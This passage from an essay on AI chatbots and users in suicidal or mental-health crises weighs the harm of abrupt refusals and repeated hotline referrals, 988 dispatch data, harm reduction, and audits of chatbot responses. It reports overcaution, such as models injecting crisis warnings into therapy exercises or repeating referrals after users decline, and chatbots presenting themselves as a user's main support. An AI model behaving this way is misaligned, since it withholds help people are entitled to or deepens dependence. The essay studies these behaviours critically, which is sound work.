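How much this matters depends on the request. A remark about alcohol and age is harmless on almost any reading, so the chatbot risks little by asking about it or continuing the conversation. If someone asks for suicide instructions, the chatbot should refuse whatever explanation they give. Asking a question is still useful, because the answer can help the chatbot decide what kind of support to offer.

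### Being told the obvious

The same man said that the advice to see a doctor infantilised him, because he had a computer and a telephone and knew perfectly well that doctors existed. He compared it to the label on a packet of headache pills that tells people to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days, an instruction he thought almost nobody follows. His complaint is partly about the insult that philosophers of paternalism describe and partly practical, since people learn to ignore advice that appears regardless of what they said.

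Not everyone knows what was obvious to him. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the main US crisis line, adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites an April 2023 survey in which only 18% of US adults had heard of the new number. Another survey that June described the service first and found that 42% had heard of it. Even among people in serious distress, the share was only 47%. Awareness has probably grown since then, but many people may still learn about the line from a first referral.

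Users learn nothing from a tenth referral to the 988 crisis line. A company cannot know in advance whether an adult has heard of 988, but its software can track whether the chatbot has already mentioned it.

Generic advice can also be impossible to follow. A disabled participant in the study objected to suggestions that she take a walk or enjoy nature, which she said could cause her more distress. The chatbot would have done better to ask what she could do, or not to mention exercise.

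### Losing support abruptly

Several participants described a refusal as the loss of a relationship. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend said he felt he was losing one. Another felt betrayed when a chatbot would not help him in an online argument, even though he knew it was a machine following safety rules. Some adults felt a similar loss when OpenAI withdrew an entire model, GPT-4o. A professional in the study worried most about people who already feel hopeless, because they may take a refusal as proof that not even a chatbot wants to help them.

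Softer wording doesn't always solve this. The disabled participant felt ashamed when she first received an open refusal, as though she had said something improper. But she came to prefer open refusals to what she called "camouflage", in which stock phrases appear inside paragraphs that seem to continue the conversation. She thought camouflage might feel gentler to a new user, but once she had learned to recognise it, it undermined her trust in everything else the chatbot wrote. With an open refusal, she at least knew that something she had said had triggered a rule.

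She did like a reply in which the companion app Replika said it was still learning to talk about a topic. That wording puts the fault on the software instead of the user. But it would be misleading if the company had decided that the chatbot should never discuss the topic, and a user who found this out would have another reason to distrust the chatbot.

Some people later change their minds. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later said that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and he wished he had listened earlier without getting angry. Defenders of paternalism hope for this kind of later agreement. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The man who had felt betrayed eventually decided the machine was only trying to be safe, but he still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about prayer switched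 to Gemini, which she found less deep but willing to give her some guidance.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage that a sudden ending may do. They call it secondary because the protection itself causes it. In their account, a distressed person confides in a chatbot and begins to feel safe, but then a safety rule replaces the sympathetic replies with a script. The person experiences this as rejection, and may feel ashamed or abandoned and become less willing to seek help from software or from people.

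Ni and Yang argue mainly by analogy with therapy. Ending therapy suddenly, without preparing the client or arranging other care, counts as abandonment under professional ethics because it can cause distress and mistrust. They acknowledge that a chatbot conversation is not therapy, since it lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability, but they think it can produce similar trust, which a refusal can break. Their main example is one anonymous social-media post by a user who felt that a chatbot had given complete empathy until a safety warning interrupted.

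The alternative they propose is a staged refusal, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot would still withhold what the rule forbids, but it would do the following along the way:

- explain its limits before a crisis arises;
- slow the conversation down and acknowledge the person's distress;
- say plainly that a safety rule restricts the topic, and that the restriction comes from the chatbot's design and is not the person's fault;
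- offer two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a draft message to a friend or a plan for calling a helpline;
- help with the chosen option, check that it suits the person and make it easy to come back.

Ni and Yang acknowledge that both the harm and the remedy are hypotheses. They did not measure how often abrupt refusals hurt people, or separate any such harm from the distress that led someone to the chatbot. They also warn that the extra steps they propose could keep a person in a dangerous conversation for longer. Ni disclosed founding a company that works on AI in education and mental health.

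Some parts of the proposal seem worth adopting before there is evidence for them, because explaining a rule plainly and offering a choice would do little harm even if the theory were wrong. The emotional parts need more caution. A steady acknowledgement of his excitement might calm the man in case B, or he might take it as support for his mission. The woman who disliked disguised refusals could find a long series of sympathetic phrases worse than a short, honest refusal.

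### Being sent to help that is unavailable or feared

A referral helps only if care is available. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that half of US adults who need mental-health services get no treatment, so advice to see a therapist can sound empty. The 988 line is free and open at all hours, but its capacity is under strain. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to 988 centres between July 2022 and September 2025, and KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* describes staff shortages at many centres.

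Fear of 988 is harder to remedy. The disabled participant in Tang and colleagues' study avoided the line because she thought it might send police to check on her. She said it had looked up her location before. In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 adults for the Pew Charitable Trusts, 41% were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement, 40% that they would have to go to hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail. These figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for the organisation that runs the line. CBS News reported the first two concerns at around one in five, possibly because it used a narrower measure of worry.

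988's policy is to contact emergency services as a last resort, when an attempt is under way or when someone at imminent risk cannot or will not take steps to stay safe. Drapeau added up reports from local centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023.

| What happened | Calls | Share of 1,968,317 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services went with the caller's agreement | 16,779 | 0.85% |
| Emergency services went without it | 16,402 | 0.83% |
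| Emergency services went but could not find the person | 5,578 | 0.28% |
| All dispatches | 38,759 | 2.0% |

About one call in 120 therefore led to a dispatch without consent, or one in 90 if everyone the services could not find had also objected. The chance is much higher for callers whom the counsellor judges to be at imminent risk. There were 66,209 such calls, and the number of dispatches without consent was about a quarter of that. The centres recorded risk and dispatches separately, so the two sets of calls may not overlap completely. But a 2016 study by Gould and colleagues, which Drapeau summarises, found almost the same proportion, 24.6%, among 491 imminent-risk calls.

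The 2% figure is therefore accurate but a little misleading as reassurance. The woman in case A, who has no plan, would probably face a very small chance of an unwanted visit, while a caller who described a plan and refused all other help would face a much larger one. Practice may also vary by place. In 2007 data from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Drapeau warns that reporting was inconsistent, and by late 2023 only 20 of the local centres in his main dataset were still sending in figures.

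Concern about being located adds to the mistrust. GAO explains that 988 generally uses a caller's approximate location to route the call to a local centre, without tracing it to an address. Counsellors cannot trace calls, but 911 centres can, and Indiana Public Radio reported researchers' complaint that callers are not told about the connection to 911. A chatbot that recommends 988 could at least explain when the line may contact emergency services.

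A call by a friend or relative can also lead to an unwanted dispatch. Among 2,407 such calls about someone at imminent risk in fiscal year 2021, centres recorded 493 dispatches without the person's agreement and 334 with it. An adult who sets up an alert such as Trusted Contact may have agreed that a friend should hear about a crisis without expecting the friend to ring 988 or the police to arrive.

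### What happens after an unwanted intervention

The best case for sending help without consent is an attempt already in progress, because the person could die while responders wait for agreement. Crisis centres have also erred by not sending help. When researchers listened to calls at US centres in 2003 and 2004, they identified 33 attempts in progress, and emergency services went to only six. That finding led to the line's guidelines on imminent risk. *A Qualitative Investigation of Preparedness for the Launch of 988* reports that many callers follow up on referrals from crisis lines, so a person who avoids the line out of fear may miss those referrals as well as immediate help.

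The fear of police involvement also has a basis. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research in which police responses to people in crisis ended in arrests, injuries and shootings. A participant quoted in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* said officers had beaten and handcuffed them without asking a question, but also recalled another occasion when two officers spoke to them kindly. Some clinicians share the concern. One therapist in *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can*, an interview study of queer therapists, had never told a client to call 911 and recommended mobile crisis teams or hospital emergency rooms instead.

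Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) drew on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a crisis. One of its researchers, Olka Forster, told Indiana Public Radio that interventions without consent can traumatise people and discourage them from seeking help. Trans Lifeline campaigns on the issue, and its sample cannot show how common that reaction is. Deterrence is still a serious possibility, because people who stay away do not appear in a crisis line's statistics.

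Police contact can also lead to care. In *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises*, a 2012 study of 321 people, average contacts with care services rose from 3.4 in the month before a crisis to 7.4 in the month after. The rise was greater when police called mental-health services or took the person to a crisis centre than when they handled the crisis alone. Contacts would probably have risen after a crisis anyway, so the comparison between police responses is more informative than the overall increase.

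The most rigorous evidence is on involuntary hospital treatment, and it is disputed. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied people whom doctors in the Pittsburgh area had evaluated for it. Some doctors hospitalise more of their patients than others, so if patients are assigned to doctors more or less by chance, comparing outcomes between doctors can reveal the effect of hospitalisation. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reported that, for patients on whom doctors might disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following months. About 43% of evaluations involved such patients, according to the researchers' summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2025).

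The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objected that the hospitalised patients may have been sicker, and that deaths and violent crimes were too rare in the data to support firm conclusions. The first objection applies to this study's design only if sicker patients tended to see the stricter doctors, though it would invalidate a direct comparison of hospitalised patients with everyone else. The second is a good reason to treat the size of the effect as uncertain.

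The result applies to evaluations in one county, and it doesn't cover clear-cut cases, such as a caller who has already attempted suicide. It still undermines the assumption that forced care is always safer when the case is unclear.

Most of the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referrals despite these problems, because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis. One admitted that a bare hotline number can feel as if the chatbot is hanging up. She suggested asking whether the person would rather use 988 or Crisis Text Line, a text-based service, to give them some choice. Companies may not be free to drop referrals. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires companion-chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, though it doesn't stop them from adding an explanation or a choice.

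### Whether refusals or chatbots isolate people

Critics say refusals can take away a lonely person's only listener. The disabled participant used a chatbot partly to save her limited energy for the people she could see. She said losing it would leave her "more alone and more sad", not give her a full social calendar. Her account is a good reason not to assume that time with a chatbot always replaces time with friends.

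Defenders can answer that the chatbot itself may be making people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

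But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, and every participant had a chatbot. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot for longer. Among the randomly assigned types, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) mentions a sample of users in which 90% were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with people. This could mean that AI companions displace friends, or that people who are already withdrawing find them more appealing.

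Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing causation. They assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others. A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

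With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out smaller effects. Ten minutes a day is also very different from spending every night with a chatbot during a crisis. The trial is evidence against the idea that companions quickly make most people lonely, but it provides little evidence about the heaviest users.

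None of this research tested the effects of refusals. Even if heavy use deepens loneliness, someone cut off at 2 a.m. might open another chatbot or talk to nobody rather than turn to other people. A sudden refusal could also hurt someone who was relying on a chatbot that night, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

Research still lacks a randomised trial of refusals themselves. Such a trial would assign adults who use a chatbot for support to a brief refusal with a hotline number, a staged refusal like Ni and Yang's, or a continued conversation that mentions the hotline once. No group would get dangerous instructions. Researchers would follow everyone for several weeks, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and measure distress, loneliness, time with other people and whether they sought help.

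A trial comparing two groups would need about 3,800 people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in help-seeking from 10% to 12%. That is a large number for a university but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A trial of that size could show whether a style of refusal drives people away from help, but not whether it saves lives, because suicide deaths would be far too rare to compare between the groups.

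## Harm reduction and what to do when an adult declines help

Drug services faced a similar problem decades before chatbots. Clinics that treated only people who agreed to stop using drugs lost contact with those who refused, including many of the people in most danger. In the 1980s, services in cities such as Amsterdam and Liverpool began giving out sterile needles because shared ones were spreading hepatitis and HIV. Their approach became known as harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from a risky behaviour without making help conditional on stopping it.

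Staff at a needle exchange do not have to approve of injecting. They assume that a client who refuses treatment this week is still better off without HIV, and that someone who keeps coming back for needles can ask about treatment when he is ready. Later services applied the same reasoning to overdoses by giving drug users naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, or letting them inject under supervision.

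A chatbot that stops discussing suicidal thoughts when the user declines a hotline makes its help conditional, as the older clinics did. Harm reduction would remove that condition without obliging the chatbot to do whatever the user asks. Nothing makes suicide safer in the way that a clean needle makes injecting drugs safer, but the principle that a person who turns down one kind of help should still get another applies to both.

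### The dispute over self-injury

Many people injure themselves to cope with distress, without intending to die. Hospitals often try to stop them by removing objects and watching them closely. In *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?*, Sullivan (2017) argued that clinicians should sometimes let a patient continue to self-injure as part of an agreed treatment programme, because this causes less harm overall than prevention. He said forced prevention "can exacerbate rather than contain the problem" (quoted in NCPS's *Allow some mental health patients to self harm says researcher*), and he thought it sets staff and patients against each other. His blog post about the argument (Sullivan, 2017) opens with plans to let drug users in Glasgow inject under supervision.

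Pickard and Pearce (2017), in *Balancing costs and benefits*, accept much of this. They agree that self-injury is a choice and that people who are not acutely ill usually have the capacity to make it. They say that clinicians outside hospital already encourage patients to reflect, take responsibility, limit the damage and look after their injuries, and that trying to prevent self-injury altogether in that setting would be impractical and legally and ethically doubtful. But they reject the idea that hospital staff should supply implements or teach anatomy.

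Their objections are mostly about what happens on a ward. Self-injury can spread from patient to patient, and it escalated on specialist units that had tried harm reduction, including one where Pearce worked in the 1990s. A patient's risk can also change very quickly, so staff would sometimes provide the means for a death. A patient who already feels worthless might take harm reduction to mean "We won't stop you from hurting yourself because you are not worth it."

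Pickard and Pearce also think self-injury differs too much from drug use for the comparison to hold. Most people who take drugs want pleasure, company or relief, and the damage is a side effect, so they have good reason to use safety advice as intended. Someone who injures herself means to cause damage and might use safety advice to cause more. Both articles are based on principle, clinical experience and earlier research, and neither includes a new study of which approach leaves patients with fewer injuries.

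Like a clinician working outside hospital, a chatbot cannot search a room or lock a cupboard. It can talk to someone who self-injures without demanding a promise to stop, help her notice what sets off the urge, and encourage her to get injuries treated. But the argument about safety advice applies even more strongly to a chatbot, because a clinician knows the patient and will see her again. That supports always refusing to explain how to self-injure, even when the user says she wants to do it more safely.

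Harm reduction may not suit everyone who self-injures. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said that some people who lack the means to injure themselves don't do so, and learn that they can cope better than they expected. The expert recommended a separate plan for each patient. A chatbot could help someone follow such a plan, but a plan that tolerates some injury needs to be agreed with a clinician who can review it and take responsibility for it.

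### What helplines do when a caller refuses

The work of Samaritans, a British charity whose volunteers have listened to people in despair since 1953, is closer to what a chatbot does. *Our mission vision and values* includes among the charity's principles that people have a right to find their own solution, and that telling them what to do "takes responsibility away from them". Befrienders Worldwide (2023), an international network of helplines, goes further with a policy that callers keep the right to make decisions "even if that decision is to take their own life", subject to local law.

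For many years Samaritans volunteers would not step in to stop a caller who had decided to die, although the charity existed to prevent suicide. It revised its policies on self-determination, confidentiality and threats to others in 2023–24, so the older position is better evidence of its reasoning than of its current practice.

According to *Suicide Calls*, the Nightline Association's guidance for student-run listening services, helplines usually call an ambulance without consent when a caller has taken steps to end their life and the helpline knows where they are, or when the caller is incoherent or unconscious. They normally ask for consent first, and at least tell the caller what they are doing. Some explain the policy as soon as a caller mentions suicide, so the caller can decide whether to give their location.

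Asking adults about suicide is compatible with respecting their self-determination. Samaritans expects its volunteers to ask callers about suicidal feelings, even if the callers haven't raised them. The volunteer finds out how serious the situation is, and the caller still decides what to do. In case A, the chatbot could therefore ask the woman whether she has a plan without giving her the hotline number.

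Some of this transfers to software better than the rest.

| Practice | Could a chatbot do it? |
|---|---|
| Helping someone who declines a referral | Yes, if the company lets it carry on talking |
| Asking directly about suicide | Yes, but it cannot hear slurred speech or a long silence |
| Explaining in advance when it will override a refusal | Yes, if the company has a settled rule |
| Giving advice about self-injury | Only on aftercare and getting treatment |
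| Following up the next day or sending help | Not by itself; a company would need staff and the user's agreement |
| Keeping someone company | In part, because people can feel heard although nobody is there |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Samaritans lists human contact among its values, and its strategy for 2026–2036 credits its work to "the power of human connection" (Samaritans, 2026). Some callers will find it comforting that a volunteer chose to work a night shift when she could have been at home in bed. A chatbot can produce the same sentences, but nobody has given up a night's sleep to write them. Other people are drawn to the chatbot because they do not have to feel guilty about keeping anyone awake.

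### The community-helper proposal

Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to behave like community helpers, also called gatekeepers. These are trained laypeople, such as teachers and religious leaders, who recognise a crisis, listen, and connect the person to care. An early description of the approach, from 1971, was "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure" and preferred the routes by which troubled people in a community already found help. In their version for chatbots, the software would

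- ask directly about risk when it detects warning signs, and respond in proportion to the answer;
- keep talking before and during a referral, without encouraging the user to depend on it;
- look with the user for a next step that is feasible, such as a peer-support group, an online counselling appointment or help with housing;
- offer immediate support if the user wants it, for instance by writing a safety plan or rehearsing a call to a crisis line;
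- discuss mental illness and suicide openly, steering towards safety without refusing difficult subjects;
- admit its limits, explain what happens to private information, and say that trained people are a more reliable choice.

Under the proposal, a chatbot would recommend emergency care even if the user objects. This amounts to a fixed protection, but the proposal sets no threshold for when it should start. It also leaves design problems open. For example, if someone's chatbot has spent months playing a comic alien, a sudden switch to a sober helper may be jarring, but advice from the alien could be worse.

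Seven of the 14 people who signed the proposal worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, for at least part of the time they were preparing it. That tie matters most for the recommendation that governments consider a liability safe harbour, which would protect developers from some legal claims if they could show that their product followed design guidelines for crisis support.

If fear of lawsuits leads to blanket refusals, as Kaveladze and colleagues argue, a safe harbour should reduce them. But a family whose relative died after a conversation that followed the guidelines might lose its claim, and nobody has yet shown that the guidelines save lives or increase the use of care. Kaveladze and colleagues also call for independent audits. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if these audits came first and tested whole conversations.

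### What people did after talking to a chatbot

The closest evidence for the proposal comes from a survey in which Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 adults to write about their most memorable use of a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. All ten researchers on the survey signed the proposal, so the evidence is not independent.

Most respondents (79%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the experience. A third had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared that people would judge them. The most common uses were venting (44%) and asking for advice (19%). Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 16% went to sleep. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had helped them stay calm enough to phone their regular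 therapist in the morning.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One found the repetition frustrating and went to bed. Even in a random sample, zero out of 53 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.5%. This sample was not random, and more than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, so the result may reflect who answered as much as what the chatbots did.

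The survey can't show that the chatbots caused the good outcomes. Everyone in it had used a chatbot in a crisis, so there was no comparison group, and some would have slept or phoned a therapist anyway. People who had good experiences may also have been more eager to describe them. Only four participants described active suicidal thoughts at the time, so the results mostly concern arguments, grief, worsening depression and panic. Ajmani and colleagues did not study delusions.

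They recommend "bridge conversations," in which the chatbot helps the user think of one person to approach and work out what to say. One advocate suggested asking whether the user had a place or a person to go to the next day. The woman in case A already has a therapist, so the chatbot might help her write a few lines about tonight to read out at her next appointment.

### When crisis advice interrupts treatment

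A crisis referral can also be the wrong response when a person's distress is part of treatment. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until it lessens. A therapist who comforts them too early can strengthen their habit of avoiding the memory.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind. In one, a client is reliving a car crash, and the reference answer only asks her to rate her distress on a numerical scale. Two of the models told her that she was safe and should take a slow breath, and one of them also mentioned emergency services and a crisis line. In another, a client remembers being held hostage, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to follow the instructions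 of the authorities on the scene.

Three other language models judged whether each reply was what a therapist following the treatment would say. A score of 1 means every judge approved every reply.

| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
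| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The most striking scores, 0.22 to 0.33 at the highest severity, are also the least reliable. Each averages only 18 judgements, and elsewhere in the paper Sonnet's score for the same six scenarios is 0.33 instead of 0.72. The middle column covers far more scenarios and shows a smaller but still substantial problem. One judge's average score for appropriateness was 0.52 and another's was 0.90, apparently because the stricter judge recognised that the client was in exposure therapy. No clinician scored the replies, and no patient received them.

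The paper's title claims more than the experiment tested. Suhas and colleagues did not compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so they can't show that the training caused the failures. A second test, using exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a client learns to question an unhelpful thought, makes the cause less clear. When the researchers added a remark about self-harm to 29 of these exercises, Sonnet inserted safety language in 31% of cases, up from 0.7%, and lost marks for it. Qwen and Gemini, which had done badly at exposure therapy, carried on with the exercise and scored almost the same as before.

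But when a client mentions thoughts of self-harm, a therapist would normally ask about them. Sonnet often completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, which looks closer to good practice than to harm. The scoring counts any unnecessary insertion as interference, but clinicians and designers disagree about whether a safety question is unnecessary at that point.

The exposure results better support the narrower claim that a chatbot should consider the purpose of a distressing sentence before treating it as an emergency. The judges flagged 274 replies for inserting crisis resources where they did not belong, and only two came from Sonnet, so the mistake seems avoidable. The results don't show that anyone should attempt exposure therapy alone with a chatbot.

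### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

Laws and safety tests have focused on whether a chatbot makes a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens next. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026.

Each conversation opened with a scripted, simulated user expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for instance by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and wrote ten lines about medieval history. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending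 outside help.

The chatbots gave a referral in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept referring after the user refused. The mean number of refusals through which they persisted ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible ten, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 stopped referring after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. A safe harbour that tested only the first reply would have covered nearly all the conversations.

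The table below shows how differently five chatbots behaved. The first column of figures is a share of conversations, and the others are shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
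| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Persistence in recommending help is a poor measure of care by itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending it almost at once but asked about safety in every reply, and in 76% of its conversations it recommended help again after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna usually kept recommending help and asked about safety. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked why the person didn't want it.

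Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation across the 17 chatbots was −0.80, and it was −0.74 for replies to the first refusal alone. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", along with a question about safety. Community helpers learn to avoid becoming the person's main support. However, the 17 chatbots are not independent cases, since several come from the same companies, and a chatbot that agrees to keep talking will naturally say something like "I'm here."

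In all five pairs where researchers could compare a chatbot with its predecessor, the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. It fell only slightly in the two Claude lines, which started near zero, and in the Gemini line, which stayed near the maximum. The audit data don't show why. The declines might be a response to complaints about repetitive referrals or a side effect of some other change in training, and it is unclear whether they are improvements.

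The severity of the disclosure affected chatbots' persistence less than the choice of chatbot did. Chatbots persisted through 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intention to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead. Severity had a larger effect after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to a referral in 68% of conversations about intent, compared with 40% of those about passive thoughts. Their responses were therefore somewhat proportionate to severity, but a person who mentioned a plan might still get one referral from one chatbot and eleven from another.

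These results come from replies through APIs, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. A language model classified the replies, and one researcher checked 100 of them. The simulated user was scripted to reject contact with anybody, and Nepal and colleagues counted any mention of a clinician or friend as a referral. The woman in case A, however, has only asked the chatbot to leave out hotline numbers, so it could suggest that she tell her therapist about tonight without going against her wishes.

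### Dropping the referral, repeating it or asking why

The simplest response to a refusal is to drop the referral. This respects what the adult said and keeps the conversation going, which may help her more than a phone number she already knows. But a first refusal often isn't a considered decision, and Nepal and colleagues cite research that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If the chatbot stops mentioning other people and promises to stay, it may also confirm her belief that nobody else would understand.

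Repeating the referral reminds the woman that help is available, and it makes sense when something has changed. If she says at 3 a.m. that she now has a plan, the chatbot should urge her to get immediate help even though she declined it at 2 a.m. This follows from the clinical case for firm limits. Repeating the same words when nothing has changed is harder to defend, and it may make her less willing to answer a more useful question.

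Asking what stands in the way treats the refusal as information. "No" could mean several different things, and each calls for a different response.

| What she might say | What the chatbot could do |
|---|---|
| She is afraid the line will send the police | Explain when counsellors contact emergency services, and mention other kinds of support |
| Someone in the next room would hear | Ask whether she would want a text-based service |
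| An earlier call went badly | Ask what went wrong, and what would have helped |
| She doesn't want to wake a friend | Help her write a message to send in the morning |
| She has a therapist and wants company tonight | Talk to her, and help her note what to tell the therapist |

A standard referral addresses none of these reasons, and an automatic "I'm here for you" doesn't address most of them. The last answer is a competent adult's account of what she needs, not a barrier to getting help, and the chatbot should accept it unless something in the conversation casts doubt on it. Community helpers learn to persuade, so a chatbot trained on their methods might treat every answer as an objection to overcome. To avoid this, it should ask once and accept "I'd rather not say" as a complete reply.

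The question asks for more private information, and someone who is tired may not want to answer another one. No trial has shown that asking it leads more people to seek help. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. The main reasons to ask are that the question takes one sentence, can correct the chatbot's mistaken guess about the person, and leaves the decision with her.

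For case A, a reply along these lines could read:

> I'm sorry the thoughts are back. We can talk, and I'll leave the hotline numbers out. First, does tonight feel like the other nights, or are you thinking about actually doing something to end your life? I'd also like to know what puts you off the hotline, if you feel like telling me, but wanting to talk instead is reason enough. I'm an AI, so I only know what you type and can't check on you later. If you tell me you might act on this, I'll urge you to get emergency help, even though you've asked me not to bring it up. Otherwise I'll stick to what you asked. What's been going through your mind tonight? If any of it is worth telling your therapist, I can help you write it down.

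The reply grants her request before asking for anything, so the conversation doesn't depend on her giving the right answers. The safety question is direct because the answer to a vague one would be easy to misunderstand. The statement about emergency help follows helplines that explain their policy early, and it lets her decide what to disclose knowing what will follow. Mentioning the therapist points her towards a person she has already chosen. The reply doesn't promise that the chatbot will always be there, because neither the software nor the company can guarantee that.

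It is also rather long for someone awake and miserable at 2 a.m. A chatbot could save the question about the hotline for its second or third message, once she has said what is wrong. If a law such as California's requires a referral, the chatbot could give it once, with an explanation, and then continue in the same way. If she answers that tonight is different, the chatbot should immediately urge her to contact emergency services or someone who can be with her, ask what would make that easier, and encourage her to put distance between herself and anything she might use to harm herself.

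The approach works less well in case B. The man doesn't think he needs help, so asking what stands in the way of rest may only lead him to say more about the mission. It could be more useful to ask something narrower, such as whether he has told anyone close to him about the past four days. If he names a sister, the chatbot can encourage him to call her. If he says she is part of a plot against him, he may be very ill, and the chatbot should recommend urgent medical help without arguing about the plot or agreeing that it exists.

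## OpenAI's policy of treating adults like adults

Whether an adult can decline help also depends on what the chatbot's company allows. Since 2025 OpenAI has described its policy with the slogan "treat our adult users like adults". It has used the slogan for both access to adult content, such as erotica, and freedom from restrictions that it adopted to protect users' mental health, and it has made different promises about each. The slogan is therefore not necessarily a promise to give the woman in case A the conversation she asks for, though it sounds like one.

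### What Altman promised in September 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the policy of treating adults like adults on 16 September 2025, a few weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Altman's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) describes a conflict between privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers. For adults, freedom comes first "within very broad bounds of safety". For example, ChatGPT doesn't flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. In a case Altman called much more difficult, ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts a suicide. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or help them write such a story.

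A story can depict a suicide without explaining how to carry one out, so the model can help an adult novelist with such a story and still refuse to give instructions. OpenAI's products offer users no way to change that refusal, although the words "by default" suggest that they could.

Neither example covers a suicidal adult who wants support on her own terms. Altman wrote that OpenAI would extend freedom as far as it could "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom", but he did not say whether harm to oneself counts. OpenAI's rules on self-harm show that the company counts it, though Mill would not have.

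Altman also argued that conversations with AI deserve legal protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He made exceptions, though. Automated systems would still monitor adults' conversations for serious misuse, and OpenAI might pass threats to someone's life to human reviewers.

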